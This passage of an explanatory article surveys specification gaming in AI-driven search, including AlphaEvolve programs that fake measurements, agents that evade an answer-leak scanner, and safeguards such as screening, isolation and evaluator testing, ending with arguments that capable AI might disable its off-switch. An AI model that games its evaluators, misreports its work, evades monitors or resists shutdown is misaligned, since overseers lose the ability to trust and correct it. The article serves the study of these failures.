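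A similar fault can appear when the evolving program is a coding agent that rewrites its own code. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) reports that one agent scored highly on a check meant to detect invented tool use without fixing that problem.

### What 11 mathematicians experienced

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed account of specification gaming in AlphaEvolve. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, gave 11 mathematicians access to the system for three months. The participants were faculty members and senior researchers at universities in the United States and Europe. Some rarely wrote code, while others were proficient in Python. They chose their own problems in combinatorics, geometry and probability, and ran more than 2,300 experiments.

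Each participant had a 45-minute introduction, then an interview after three or four weeks of use. The researchers also studied messages from a shared discussion channel and logs of the experiments. Two researchers independently labelled recurring patterns in the interviews and messages, then compared their labels and settled the differences.

Participants usually set up an experiment by giving a short description of the problem to an assistant based on a language model. The assistant drafted a fuller problem statement, an initial program and an evaluation function. Participants could edit these and test them quickly before starting a search that might take several days and thousands of calls to a language model.

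AlphaEvolve could not change the evaluation function, but this did not prevent gaming. One participant reported that a program had "created a new class type list in which it updated the meaning of length". The study does not include the code, but Python allows programs to do this. When an evaluator checks the length of an ordinary list, Python returns the number of items. A program can instead return an object that behaves like a list but reports whatever length the program has set. The evaluator's code is unchanged, but its measurement is wrong because the number comes from the object it is supposed to measure.

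The set-up tool included a critique agent, a language model that checked each experiment for faults before the search began. Its instructions listed patterns that had led to gaming in earlier experiments at Google DeepMind. The researchers found that it caught common problems, and participants said it helped them find flaws in their evaluation functions faster. But the study did not compare experiments with and without the agent, and the researchers acknowledged having limited evidence of how well their tools work.

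Gaming remained common despite this check. One participant said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". Another described how much effort it took to close the loopholes and get the system to search for the intended result. A list of known patterns can't include every way a new evaluator might fail, and these evaluators were usually new because the participants were working on research problems.

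The participants therefore worked out the objective through experiments. They typically ran a short search, looked at what it produced, changed the evaluation function and started again. They left a search running for several days only when the set-up seemed sound. They seldom read the programs, which could be more than 1,000 lines long. Instead they looked at the constructions, pictures of them, and how the score rose over time. Some added a separate measure as a cross-check, such as the best score among candidates with no violations.

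An exchange between a participant and the AlphaEvolve team illustrates the trade-off between guidance and accuracy. The task was to slice every edge of a shape with as few hyperplanes (the higher-dimensional equivalent of flat planes) as possible. The score depended only on the number of hyperplanes, so it didn't reflect progress towards using one fewer. The team suggested giving credit for slicing almost all the edges. The participant pointed out that slicing 99% of them is a very different problem from slicing 100%. The team then proposed a high penalty for missed edges, so that the search could pass through incomplete solutions but complete ones would still score higher.

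If the penalty for missed edges is too small, an incomplete set of hyperplanes can score better than a complete one. Suppose six hyperplanes can slice every edge, a set of five misses 1% of them, and lower scores are better. If each hyperplane adds 1 point and each missed percent adds 0.1, the set of five scores 5.1, which is better than the complete set's 6. If each missed percent adds 2 points, the set of five scores 7, which is worse. But a set of five that misses only 0.1% would then score 5.2, which is again better than 6. To rule out every such result, the designer would have to make even one missed edge add more points than the hyperplanes a set could drop by missing it.

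Bäuerle and colleagues call gaming a frequent failure pattern but give no rate. Dividing by the 2,300 experiments would give a poor estimate without more detail, because participants often ran many versions of the same problem and stopped the ones that went wrong. A participant who restarted a faulty experiment ten times could count as ten cases of gaming or as one. The participants also had no strict limits on computing. People who have only enough computing for one long run would have fewer chances to notice a fault and correct the objective.

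### Evolution in simulated regulations

The study by Liu and colleagues gives figures for a language model that writes plans instead of programs. Besides the 32 simulations of real regulations described earlier, it includes 20 invented settings with loopholes that the researchers planted and 20 rewrites of those settings in fictional worlds. The researchers gave the language model Qwen3-30B-A3B the rules, a role, and the formula for the score, but did not ask it to look for loopholes. A second language model, Gemini 3 Flash, identified the actions in each plan, estimated their effects from a fixed description of the setting, and calculated the score.

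The evolutionary method started with independently sampled plans. In each cycle, it picked two parent plans at random, with higher-scoring plans more likely to be picked. It then prompted the language model to combine them and alter the result, and kept the highest-scoring plans. The table shows the share of loopholes each method found. It includes the earlier results for the real regulations and adds the planted and fictional sets.

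| Method | Real regulations | Planted loopholes | Fictional rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Repeated prompting | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Evolutionary search | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

Liu and colleagues emphasise that reinforcement learning did best on the real regulations, but evolution was slightly ahead on the planted loopholes, and independent sampling was ahead on the fictional rewrites. They suggest that real rules contain several interacting loopholes, so a method gains more if it can keep adapting after finding the first one.

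The evolved plans for the real regulations also looked less realistic than those from reinforcement learning. On a scale from 1 to 4, a language model rated the evolved plans 2.9 for potential harm and 1.9 for feasibility, and the reinforcement learning plans 1.9 and 2.8. Selection may have favoured plans that worked in the simulator but would not work in practice. However, the study does not report these ratings for independently sampled plans, so its results don't separate the effect of selection from the plan-writing model's own tendency to invent details.

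The researchers also tested whether closing loopholes would stop the model from finding more. During reinforcement learning, whenever a plan succeeded through a loophole, a language model wrote a new rule against it and added the rule to the next prompt. In five of the real settings, the researchers extended training from 10 rounds to 100. The model being trained found 12 to 65 different loopholes in each setting and kept finding new ones throughout.

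Many patches banned the visible form of a plan without removing the reason it worked. Later plans often used the same mechanism in wording that complied with the patch. Similarly, if the bank in the earlier example ignored deposits made in the last day, applicants who borrow money for a day to show a high balance could borrow it for two days instead.

But patching had some effect. In four of the five settings, the best scores came early. By the last round, none of the sampled plans passed the study's checks in four settings, and 17% passed in the fifth. Each round had only six plans, so this is weak evidence that the loopholes were gone, but the patches seem to have made them harder to use. In a separate test, the researchers closed the most common remaining loopholes one at a time. Those found by reinforcement learning lasted longer than those found by evolution, because a few patches eliminated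 many of the evolved plans at once.

All these results depend on language models as simulator and judge. The judge agreed with human labels on 93 of 100 pairs of plans and patches, which supports its use for counting loopholes. This agreement is weaker evidence about whether the plans would work against a real institution, where people could notice them and respond.

### How much does breeding add?

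On the real regulations, independent sampling found about as many loopholes as evolutionary search. Oved and colleagues found a similar pattern for ordinary performance when they compared the two approaches by cost. They measured cost in *tokens*, the short pieces of text that language models read and write, because the cost of using a model depends mainly on how many it processes.

The study included 600 runs across five tasks and three evolutionary methods, with OpenAI's gpt-5-mini as the language model. It also included 8,000 programs per task, generated independently from the task description alone. Each evolved candidate took between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens because its prompt included the parent program and other earlier programs, while each independent sample took between 4,000 and 6,000. Comparing equal numbers of candidates had therefore given the evolutionary methods about six times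 as many tokens.

When Oved and colleagues matched the number of tokens and removed programs that exploited the scorer, evolution was at most 5% better than sampling in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and method, and slightly worse in one of those 12. Evolution kept a clear advantage, 23% to 28%, only on the Heilbronn problem, which asks for points placed in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. On that task, repeated edits to a good program kept improving it.

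This doesn't show that independent sampling is generally as good. The comparison stopped at the largest budget the independent samples could cover. At that point, sampling had nearly levelled off on most tasks while the evolutionary methods were still improving, so a larger budget would probably favour evolution more. The result also depends on the language model. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same pattern on the two mathematical tasks, but with Gemini 2.5 Flash on the other three, evolution was 30% better on average and up to 59% better on one.

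The study also reports how often gaming occurred, which the study of mathematicians does not, but it covers only faults the researchers knew how to check for. Besides the scheduling task described earlier, they examined Cloudcast, which plans how to send data between computing centres, and PRISM, which schedules requests to language models. The table shows in how many gpt-5-mini runs the highest-scoring program was an exploit.

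| Task | What the scorer accepted | Runs with an exploit on top |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | 3 of 300 transactions scheduled | 3 of 120 |
| Cloudcast | No data delivered | 2 of 113 |
| Cloudcast | A false price for the transfer | 2 of 113 |
| PRISM | 2% of requests served | 22 of 120 |
| Circle packing | No fault found | 0 of 120 |
| Heilbronn | No fault found | 0 of 120 |

The PRISM figure shows what would have happened without an extra check. The logs recorded how many requests each program served, so Oved and colleagues could exclude the exploits before comparing scores. With the false prices, the evaluator calculated the cost from network data the program had submitted instead of from the real network. The measurement relied on information from the candidate, as it did with the program that redefined length.

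### Where does the gaming come from?

Differences between the scorers explain much of the pattern in these counts. The same language model and search methods produced exploits on all three tasks whose scorers accepted incomplete or misreported work, but none in 240 runs on the two tasks whose scorers validated the output. The tasks also differ in other ways, but a program can't score well by scheduling only three transactions if the scorer requires all 300.

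Whether any candidate triggers a fault in the evaluator depends partly on the language model. On the scheduling task, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced no exploits among 118 winning programs, and gpt-5-mini produced three among 120. This difference could be chance, since if the two models were equally likely to produce exploits, all three would come from gpt-5-mini about one time in eight. The program that redefined length is stronger evidence that the model matters. It needed several correct lines of code that fitted Python's conventions, which a language model has learned but random mutation would almost never produce.

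Even if the language model rarely proposes exploits, a search that tries enough candidates will probably find one, as in the earlier calculation with a rare loophole. AlphaEvolve can generate tens of thousands of programs in one experiment.

A search can find loopholes without breeding, since independent sampling found more than half of those in the real regulations. A designer who replaced evolutionary search with independent sampling would still choose the highest-scoring candidate, which could still be an exploit. Breeding adds more candidates like the winner. In the worst scheduling run, described earlier, the search used much of its remaining budget on variations of a program that did almost none of the work.

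It is harder to tell whether breeding makes the first discovery of an exploit more likely. On the scheduling task, removing exploits did not change the comparison between sampling and EvoX, the evolutionary method whose winners were all valid. This suggests that none of the 8,000 independent samples had won with an exploit. But the three evolutionary methods together made 24,000 candidates, and an exploit took over in only three runs. If the first exploit in each run arose by chance, with a probability of one in 8,000 per candidate, 8,000 independent samples would contain no exploit about 37% of the time.

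The wording of the request may also matter. In the simulations of regulations, the language model often refused when the researchers directly asked it to find and use a loophole. It almost never refused when they asked for a plan with a high score, although many of those plans used loopholes. A safeguard that checks for harmful requests would have found nothing unusual in the second kind of request.

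None of these studies ran random mutation and a language model against the same faulty evaluator, so they can't test the claim by Dharna and colleagues that foundation models can make specification gaming worse. A language model can produce exploits that random changes would hardly ever reach, but it can also solve some tasks as intended before an exploit appears. Which effect is larger probably depends on the task, because an exploit has less competition when good solutions are hard to find.

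## Which safeguards help when the target may be wrong?

The designer can remove a flaw in the target only by changing the score, the scoring cases or the evaluator. Reading the results, checking extra metrics and testing the evaluator in advance can reveal a flaw but don't repair it. Screening also leaves the flaw in place, but is meant to stop candidates that exploit it from breeding.

### Inspecting and repairing

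The mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve found that a designer can uncover many faults by running a short search, reading the result and repairing the score. Short runs take little compute, but they can miss rare exploits. If a loophole appears in one candidate per 100,000, as in the earlier example, a short run can miss it, but a search of a million candidates is almost certain to find it.

Whether a repair lasts depends on whether the score still rewards the exploit. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used AlphaEvolve to improve prompts that test the defences of Gemini, Google's language model. In early runs, the search sometimes favoured extremely long prompts that crashed the server, because the score counted a missing reply as a successful attack. The researchers changed the score to count a missing reply as a failure. After that, no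 prompt could score by crashing the server, whereas a limit on prompt length would have blocked only one way of crashing it.

Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *Gaia2*, made a narrower fix. Their benchmark tests language-model agents on tasks in simulated phone apps, and they also used its scorer as the reward in reinforcement learning. On tasks where the agent only had to provide information, it learned to fill its replies with increasingly complex code that didn't answer the question, and the language model judging the replies accepted them. The researchers added a check on the style of the reply and saw no gaming in later experiments. But the check didn't make the judge itself harder to confuse, so a misleading reply in a normal style might still pass.

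Blocking one exploit can also lead to another replacing it. Lyu and colleagues repeated four training runs with a rule that rejected one of the worthless answer patterns. The model still exploited the judge in all four. In two of these 300-step runs, the rule blocked the pattern that had taken over the first time, but another took over only 10 or 20 steps later.

### Do readable rules make inspection easier?

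Reading a rule can reveal an error that doesn't show in its score. The rule `11####:0` got every scoring case right when all the cases ended in 0, but anyone who knows the multiplexer can see that it ignores the bit that holds the answer.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a non-evolutionary rule-learning system from the 1990s that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. One of its rules gave patients with asthma a lower risk. The data supported the rule because hospitals sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have put patients with asthma in danger. Testing the rule on held-out patients from the same hospitals would have confirmed it. Doctors could spot the problem because they knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

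In both examples, the reader already knows enough to recognise the mistake. But the experimenters could not tell whether EC-Star's short multiplexer rules were correct by reading them, and had to test the rules on every input.

Hardly anyone seems to have tested how well people understand evolved rule sets. Papers in the field usually count rules and conditions instead. Research on other readable models gives mixed evidence that readability helps people find errors. Lage and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, found that people took longer to use more complex rule sets, especially those that introduced new intermediate terms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, showed 3,800 participants a model's estimates of apartment prices. People who could see a simple formula with few inputs were better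 at predicting the model's estimates. But seeing the formula made people worse at noticing the model's large mistakes, possibly because they had too much information to take in. The participants were not property experts, and a formula is not a rule set, but the result is a reason not to assume that people will catch a model's errors because they can read it.

### Checking on metrics the search never sees

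Held-out cases can't reveal a wrong fitness function if the designer scores them with that same function, but a different metric sometimes can. For example, if a search scores rule sets for diagnosing patients by accuracy, a designer who also tracks the share of ill patients found will see at once that a rule set that answers "no" for every patient finds none.

Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to design *probes*, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, in this case to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their routine was to build an evaluator, run a small search and check metrics that the search did not optimise. If these lagged behind the score, they worked out why, made repairs and ran a larger search. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs in the final run.

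The comparison showed that some of the gains were luck. A probe's performance depends partly on the random values it starts from, so the search tended to select designs that had started from lucky values. Training each design several times from different starting values reduced this effect. By the measure used during the search, the best design closed about half the gap between the probe the search began with and a perfect one. On the study's final test measure, which weights the errors differently, the error fell by only about 28%.

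The table compares the starting probe with two designs from the search, after all three had been trained on the final training data.

| Error on test data | Starting probe | Early design | Final design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks missed in very long inputs | 87.9% | 7.8% | 4.8% |
| Attacks missed when disguised by known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 42.3% | 11.3% |
| False alarms on ordinary short requests | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
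| Weighted total of all errors | 3.53% | 2.87% | 2.53% |

*Jailbreaks* are ways of wording a request to get past a model's defences. The search's score included attacks in long inputs, where the improvement was very large, but left out jailbreaks, where both new designs did worse than the starting probe. Part of the difference may be chance, because each column describes a single trained probe and has no error bars. But a designer who saw only the weighted total would not know that there was a worse result on jailbreaks to investigate.

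An extra metric can reveal a loss but does not prevent it. The designer could add jailbreaks to the score and search again, but the jailbreak figure would then no longer be an independent check. It is also easy to let evaluation data into the score by accident. Some of the long inputs used only for evaluation in the main comparison had also contributed to the search's score. Kramár and colleagues think this did little harm, because the final design also performed well on a different model with different data.

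### Screening candidates before they breed

A designer can also have every candidate inspected during the search. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, in which one language-model agent writes programs and a second inspects each program after scoring. If the second agent flags a program as exploiting the scorer instead of solving the problem, Vesper bars that program from becoming a parent.

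The test task was to place 26 circles in a square with sides of 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The best human result is 2.634. Without screening, runs with the stronger of two language models produced scores above ten billion. No real arrangement can score more than about 2.88, because the circles' total area can't exceed the area of the square.

Under Vesper's settings, one undetected cheat can take over the population, which is divided into five islands of at most five programs each. Seven times out of ten, Vesper picks a parent from the top fifth of an island by score, and on a full island that is a single program. A cheat that scores ten billion would therefore be the parent of about 70% of the new programs on its island. Offspring that inherit the trick can score just as highly and displace the legitimate programs. After every 50 new programs, Vesper copies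 the best ones to neighbouring islands, so the cheat can spread to all five.

The reviewer therefore has to be extremely reliable. In one condition, it flagged an average of 92 programs per run. If a run contains 92 cheats and the reviewer has a 95% chance of catching each, at least one gets through 99% of the time. Even with a 99% chance of catching each, at least one gets through 60% of the time. The offspring of a cheat that gets through are also reviewed, but a reviewer that missed the trick in the parent will probably miss it in them too.

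Ishibashi and colleagues ran each condition twice with the same number of tokens. In half the conditions, the agents could look up earlier attempts in a database.

| Model writing the programs | Database | Best valid score with screening | Best valid score without screening | Programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | no | 2.63599 | 2.63599 | 7.8% |
| Stronger | yes | 2.63110 | 2.63599 | 16.6% |
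| Weaker | no | 2.62721 | 2.63586 | 0% |
| Weaker | yes | 2.61232 | 2.63598 | 0% |

The best valid scores don't support their claim that screening improved the stronger model's results. Screening made no difference in one comparison and coincided with a lower score in the other. For the weaker model, screening found nothing and used tokens that could have gone toward more programs. With two runs per condition, small differences may be due to chance. The unscreened runs also show that a cheat doesn't necessarily ruin a search, since the stronger model still found excellent valid arrangements in runs that contained impossible scores.

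The study reports no error rates for the reviewer, so some flagged programs may have been legitimate and some cheats may have passed. The weaker model was the reviewer in every condition, so it checked its own programs in the last two rows. The flag rates are therefore limited evidence that more capable models cheat more, although the impossible scores appeared only with the stronger model.

For this task, a better evaluator would be a more dependable fix. Rejecting scores above 2.88 would catch the most extreme cheats, but a cheat that reported 2.65 would still pass. An evaluator that calculates the sum from the circles themselves, and checks that they don't overlap or cross the edges, removes the flaw. Consistent with this, Oved and colleagues' circle-packing runs, whose scorer validated the output, had no exploits.

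### Isolating the evaluator

Isolation prevents candidates from accessing the evaluator's code and data. It removes flaws such as the one that let an evolved program delete the answer files.

*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates the search, the candidate's runs and the scorer. One language model, the editor, tries to improve the program that gives a second model, the agent, its instructions and tools. To find out why a version failed, the editor can read the scores, the expected answers and full records of the agent's work on 160 visible tasks, but it can write only to the agent's program and a scratch area. The agent works in a fresh workspace with a read-only copy of the program, and the researchers remove the answers and scoring information from the tasks it receives. The scoring code and the counter that limits the editor to 20 evaluations stay in a separate system.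 When the editor has finished, the researchers freeze the program and test it on 448 held-out tasks, and the editor never receives those results.

This arrangement still allows some false scores. The editor can read the visible answers and write the agent's program, so it could copy those answers into the program, which would raise the score on the visible tasks but not on the held-out ones. The agent could also look up benchmark answers on the web. The researchers could not simply block web searches because many tasks require them, so they scanned the content that reached the agent for signs of benchmark answers and gave any confirmed case a score of zero.

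The scanner can miss answers that a model has reworded or encoded, so Huang and colleagues also had a language model audit the complete records. The audit found that only one of the nine models tested as editors, MiniMax M3, had evaded the scanner. The researchers set the affected scores to zero and recalculated MiniMax M3's inflated result. They do not report how often the audit makes mistakes, so other evasions may have gone unnoticed.

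Isolation also doesn't protect an evaluator that relies on values the candidate supplies. The AlphaEvolve program that changed the meaning of length and the Cloudcast programs that supplied false prices did so without altering the evaluator's code. To prevent this, the evaluator must measure such quantities itself. Isolation can't correct a poor formula or a faulty simulator either, because a candidate can exploit those without access to them.

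### Testing the evaluator first

A designer can look for faults in the evaluation function before the search begins, as AlphaEvolve's set-up critic does by reading it. The designer can also test the evaluator on candidates whose correct scores are already known.

Froger and colleagues tested the scorer in *Gaia2* in two ways. They first altered correct sequences of actions, making some changes that should not matter and others that made the sequence wrong, and checked the scorer's verdicts. This is quick, but they note that such tests "only catch anticipated behaviors". They then labelled 450 real runs by hand. The scorer accepted 95% of the successful runs, and 99% of the runs it accepted had succeeded. A simpler judge, which gave a language model all the criteria at once, accepted 83% of the successful runs, but only 53% of the runs it accepted had succeeded.

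Even the better scorer may be less reliable under selection than it was on the 450 runs. Those runs came from agents attempting the tasks in the ordinary way, whereas a search favours whatever the scorer accepts. If a scorer wrongly accepts one failure in 200, it will accept about 50 of the 10,000 failed candidates a search might produce, and breeding will then produce more like them.

Lyu and colleagues' exposure measure therefore also includes how often the model being trained produces each worthless answer. Estimating this took 4,000 sampled answers, about 5% of the number in one training run. The table compares exposure with the judge's acceptance rate alone.

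| Test | What exposure predicted | Correct with exposure | Correct with acceptance rate alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main runs with exploitation | Which pattern takes hold first | 12 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Runs with only two patterns added | Which pattern takes hold first | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Runs with one pattern blocked | Which pattern takes hold first | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Runs with three new judges | Whether any pattern takes hold | 8 of 9 | not reported |

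In all six runs in the second row, exposure also predicted the range of training steps in which exploitation began. In the one blocked run where exposure gave the wrong prediction, the judge accepted the predicted pattern only 30% of the time, compared with 26% for the model's ordinary answers, so training gave little extra reward for that pattern.

A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether it would be exploited. Of two related judges, the one with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three runs on hard questions, while the one with 93.3% accuracy was exploited in only one. The more accurate judge was much more likely to accept two of the worthless patterns.

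The method predicts only the first exploit, which another pattern later replaced in some runs. It also covers only patterns that the researchers already know. They tested it on one small model that they had taught those patterns.

They did not test it on evolutionary search, where an exploit can become a parent after a single high score. In their runs, a pattern took hold only after hundreds of rewards. A sample of 4,000 proposals would usually miss an exploit that appears once in 20,000, while a search of 100,000 would produce it about five times. A designer can therefore use an advance test to decide which known fault to repair first, but a clean result doesn't show that the evaluator is safe.

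### Letting people choose, or letting the tests evolve

The remaining safeguards change the basis of selection. Pareto selection does this in a limited way by keeping measures separate instead of adding them up, and lexicase selection does the same with cases. Both still depend on the measures and cases the designer supplies.

In *interactive evolution*, a person looks at the candidates and picks the parents. Richard Dawkins popularised the idea in 1986 with a program that let users breed branching shapes. The method needs no fitness formula, so it suits goals that people can recognise more easily than define, such as an attractive design. Its main limit is fatigue. Hideyuki Takagi's survey *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (2001) reports that people can usually manage only 10 to 20 generations. With 20 candidates per generation, that is at most 400 candidates, compared with the 2,500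 designs in the search for probes.

A person can also misjudge what they see. A human judge rewarded the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. A designer can score many more candidates by training a model to imitate the person's judgments, but the search may then exploit the model's errors.

*Co-evolution* keeps the formula fixed and evolves the scoring cases. Daniel Hillis demonstrated this in 1990 with sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of steps that each compare two numbers and swap them if they are in the wrong order. He also evolved a second population, made up of lists to sort, which scored higher when the networks failed to sort them. The best network evolved for 16 numbers needed 65 comparisons when fixed rules chose the lists and 61 when the lists evolved, one more than the best network known.

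Evolving the test inputs can fill a gap in the scoring cases. A population of test inputs would soon include some that start with 11 and end in 1, because the rule `11####:0` gets them wrong. But evolving the inputs can't repair a faulty definition of the right answer. An empty list passes GenProg's sorting test for every possible input, so evolution can't find a harder one.

Co-evolution can also stall if the tests become so hard that every candidate fails, because equal scores give the search no guidance. If the tests no longer check for an old weakness, candidates can reacquire it without losing points.

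### Novelty search and deceptive targets

A target is *deceptive* if it scores the best candidate highest but still leads the search away from it. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley (2011) studied an example in which neural networks steered a simulated robot through a maze. The usual score was how close the robot finished to the goal. In the harder of their two mazes, a dead end ran close to the goal, while the real route first led away from the goal. The score therefore favoured robots that drove into the dead end, although a robot that reached the goal would have scored higher.

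*Novelty search* ignores the distance to the goal and rewards robots for finishing somewhere new. Its score is

novelty = (1/*k*) × (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *dₖ*)

Here *d*₁ to *dₖ* are the distances from the robot's finishing point to the *k* nearest finishing points of other robots, including an archive of earlier ones. Suppose many robots have finished in the dead end, about 2 units apart. Another robot that finishes there scores about 2. A robot that finishes in an unexplored corridor, 30 units from its nearest neighbours, scores about 30, even if it is further from the goal. Once many robots have finished in the dead end, new robots therefore score more by finishing elsewhere.

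Lehman and Stanley ran each method 40 times. In the hard maze, selection by distance to the goal succeeded in 3 runs and novelty search in 39. Random selection succeeded in 4, so selecting by distance did no better than selecting at random. In the easier maze, novelty search needed about a third as many trials as selection by distance.

Searching for novelty also requires a measure, which can be wrong too. In a maze, comparing robots by where they finish works well because a robot has to reach new places before it can reach the goal. If the designer instead compared them by the direction they faced at the end, the search could find every direction without any robot leaving the first corridor. In Pokémon Red, a reward for screens that looked new kept the agent beside animated water and flowers.

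Novelty search also needs limited room for useless novelty. When Lehman and Stanley removed part of the maze's outer wall, robots could keep finding new places to finish outside it. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, and selection by distance to the goal succeeded in 2.

Novelty search still needs a test of success. In the maze, a robot had to finish near the goal, which was exactly what the researchers wanted. With GenProg's sorting test, novelty search would also accept the empty list. It can therefore help when a target is deceptive, but it doesn't correct a misspecified one. It may even find simulator faults more readily, because a robot that uses a bug to pass through a wall can finish where no other robot has been.

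## What do these failures show about the risk from advanced AI?

When a simulated tower falls over, a research team loses some time. Several writers have argued that the same kind of fault could cause serious and even permanent harm if a much more capable system were acting in the world. Their argument has three premises: goals are hard to state in full, strong optimisers find the gaps, and capable systems act where nobody can undo the errors.

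### From a wrong target to serious harm

The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that if a machine acts so fast or so irrevocably that people can't step in, they had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want and not a "colorful imitation" of it.

In his essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), showed how much a stated goal can leave out. He imagined a machine that brings about whichever future scores highest under its user's formula. The user wants to rescue their mother from a burning building, but the formula scores only her distance from the building's centre, whether or not she is alive. The machine also has a regret button, and any future in which the user presses it gets a huge penalty. A future in which a burning beam kills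 the user before they can reach the button avoids that penalty and scores very high.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) has a similar example, in which a machine told to make people smile paralyses their faces into permanent smiles. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, gives the more ordinary example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess, and so could cover the mess up.

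Krcah's two failed definitions of a jump support the premise that goals are hard to state. But the difficulty varies with the task. People can define matrix multiplication exactly, for example, and a program can check the answer.

There is also good evidence that strong optimisers find solutions their designers did not expect, including good ones. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol so unusual that players thought its operator had made a mistake. David Silver, one of its developers, recalls in the collection by Dharna and colleagues that the move turned out to be brilliant. The result of a Go game shows whether an odd strategy works, but someone who must approve an equally odd plan for a power grid may have no safe way to test it.

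The premise about irreversible errors depends most on how capable the system is. Stuart Russell argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off. Suppose finishing the task is worth 10 points and there is a 30% chance that someone will switch the robot off first. Leaving the switch alone is worth 7 points on average, while disabling it is worth 9 if doing so deducts 1 point. A system that compares plans by expected score will disable the switch, even though its goal doesn't mention survival. Bostrom makes the same argument about acquiring money, computing power and influence, which help with almost any goal.

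Russell's remedy is to build machines that are uncertain about the goal. Suppose a robot estimates that a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 points on average, while waiting for the owner, who will stop the plan if it is bad, is worth 6. The advantage of waiting disappears if the robot becomes certain of the goal, or if the owner can't tell good plans from bad ones.

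Even if all three premises are true, catastrophe follows only if the system can also resist correction and gains more from resisting than from cooperating. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, expects AI systems with goals unlike ours to seek legal rights, take jobs and trade with people instead of overthrowing institutions. This is plausible while neither side can easily overpower the other, but less reassuring if the gap in power becomes very large or if the systems are good at finding loopholes in the laws meant to bind them.

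### Faults that people caught and patched

Researchers found the evolved cheats and mostly fixed them. If engineers can do the same with advanced AI, misspecified targets may be more a source of extra work than a danger.

But this kind of repair works only when people can see the fault and can safely trigger it. Some faults stay hidden because a system behaves differently when tested, as when Ofria's organisms stopped copying themselves. Others are too harmful to discover by trial. A hospital that followed the faulty rule about asthma and pneumonia would have discovered the fault through its patients' deaths.

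Testing in advance can also take very many trials. If a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). After 1,000 clean tests, this upper limit is about 0.3%. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean tests, and the result applies only if the tests resemble the situations the system will face in use.

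Laws also go through repeated cycles in which people find loopholes and close them, often slowly. In simulations of real regulations, Liu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning tended to rediscover loopholes in the order institutions had closed them. It also found some that correspond to reforms nobody has enacted yet, so those loopholes are presumably still open. This suggests that a search can find loopholes before institutions close them, at least in a simulator.

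The objection is therefore good for systems that people can test easily and stop at any time, but much weaker for systems where people wouldn't notice a fault until it caused a serious failure.

### Systems that understand what people mean

The machine in Yudkowsky's essay grants wishes in an absurdly literal way. Language models generally don't interpret requests like this. If someone asks one how to get their mother out of a burning building, its answer will be about getting her out alive.

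In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic. They had described the problem of *value identification*, or specifying a function that rates how good any outcome is. Barnett thought GPT-4 came close to providing such a function, because people could ask it about an outcome and get a judgment about as good as an ordinary person's. He claimed that MIRI had expected both writing down the right goal and getting an AI to pursue it to be difficult, and that the first now looked easier. He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

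As evidence, he cited a 2017 talk by Nate Soares of MIRI about the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. The first difficulty Soares named was that the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cared about.

Yudkowsky replied in a comment on Barnett's post that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people approve of. He wrote that the complexity of human values matters because someone has to get all of it into the AI's preferences, which is a different and harder task than getting it into the AI's predictions. He compared progress on prediction to making better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Such a machine might include the bearings, but they are not what makes it hard to build. Barnett answered that he had explicitly avoided the claim Yudkowsky was rebutting.

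Another exchange in the comments was about whether a short piece of code could specify human values by asking GPT what is good. One reply was that a program could also phone a random person and ask, and that nobody thinks this would solve the problem. The response was that a person on the phone is slow and lacks context, whereas an AI system could have a language model built into its own reasoning.

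A language model used this way is an evaluator. Like the judges that Lyu and colleagues tested, it may be accurate on ordinary answers and still accept the unusual ones that a strong search selects. Barnett's point therefore shows that a good first version of the score is easier to write, but not that the score will stay accurate when a search selects for high scores.

It also leaves open whether a system will pursue a goal that it understands. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that AI agents sometimes ignore instructions not to cheat, even while mentioning those instructions in their written reasoning. Misunderstanding is unlikely to be the cause in such cases. MIRI has argued for years that a system can understand a goal without pursuing it, but the finding fits how training works. If the score depends on passing a test, training reinforces whatever passes it, including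 cheating that the model could describe as cheating.

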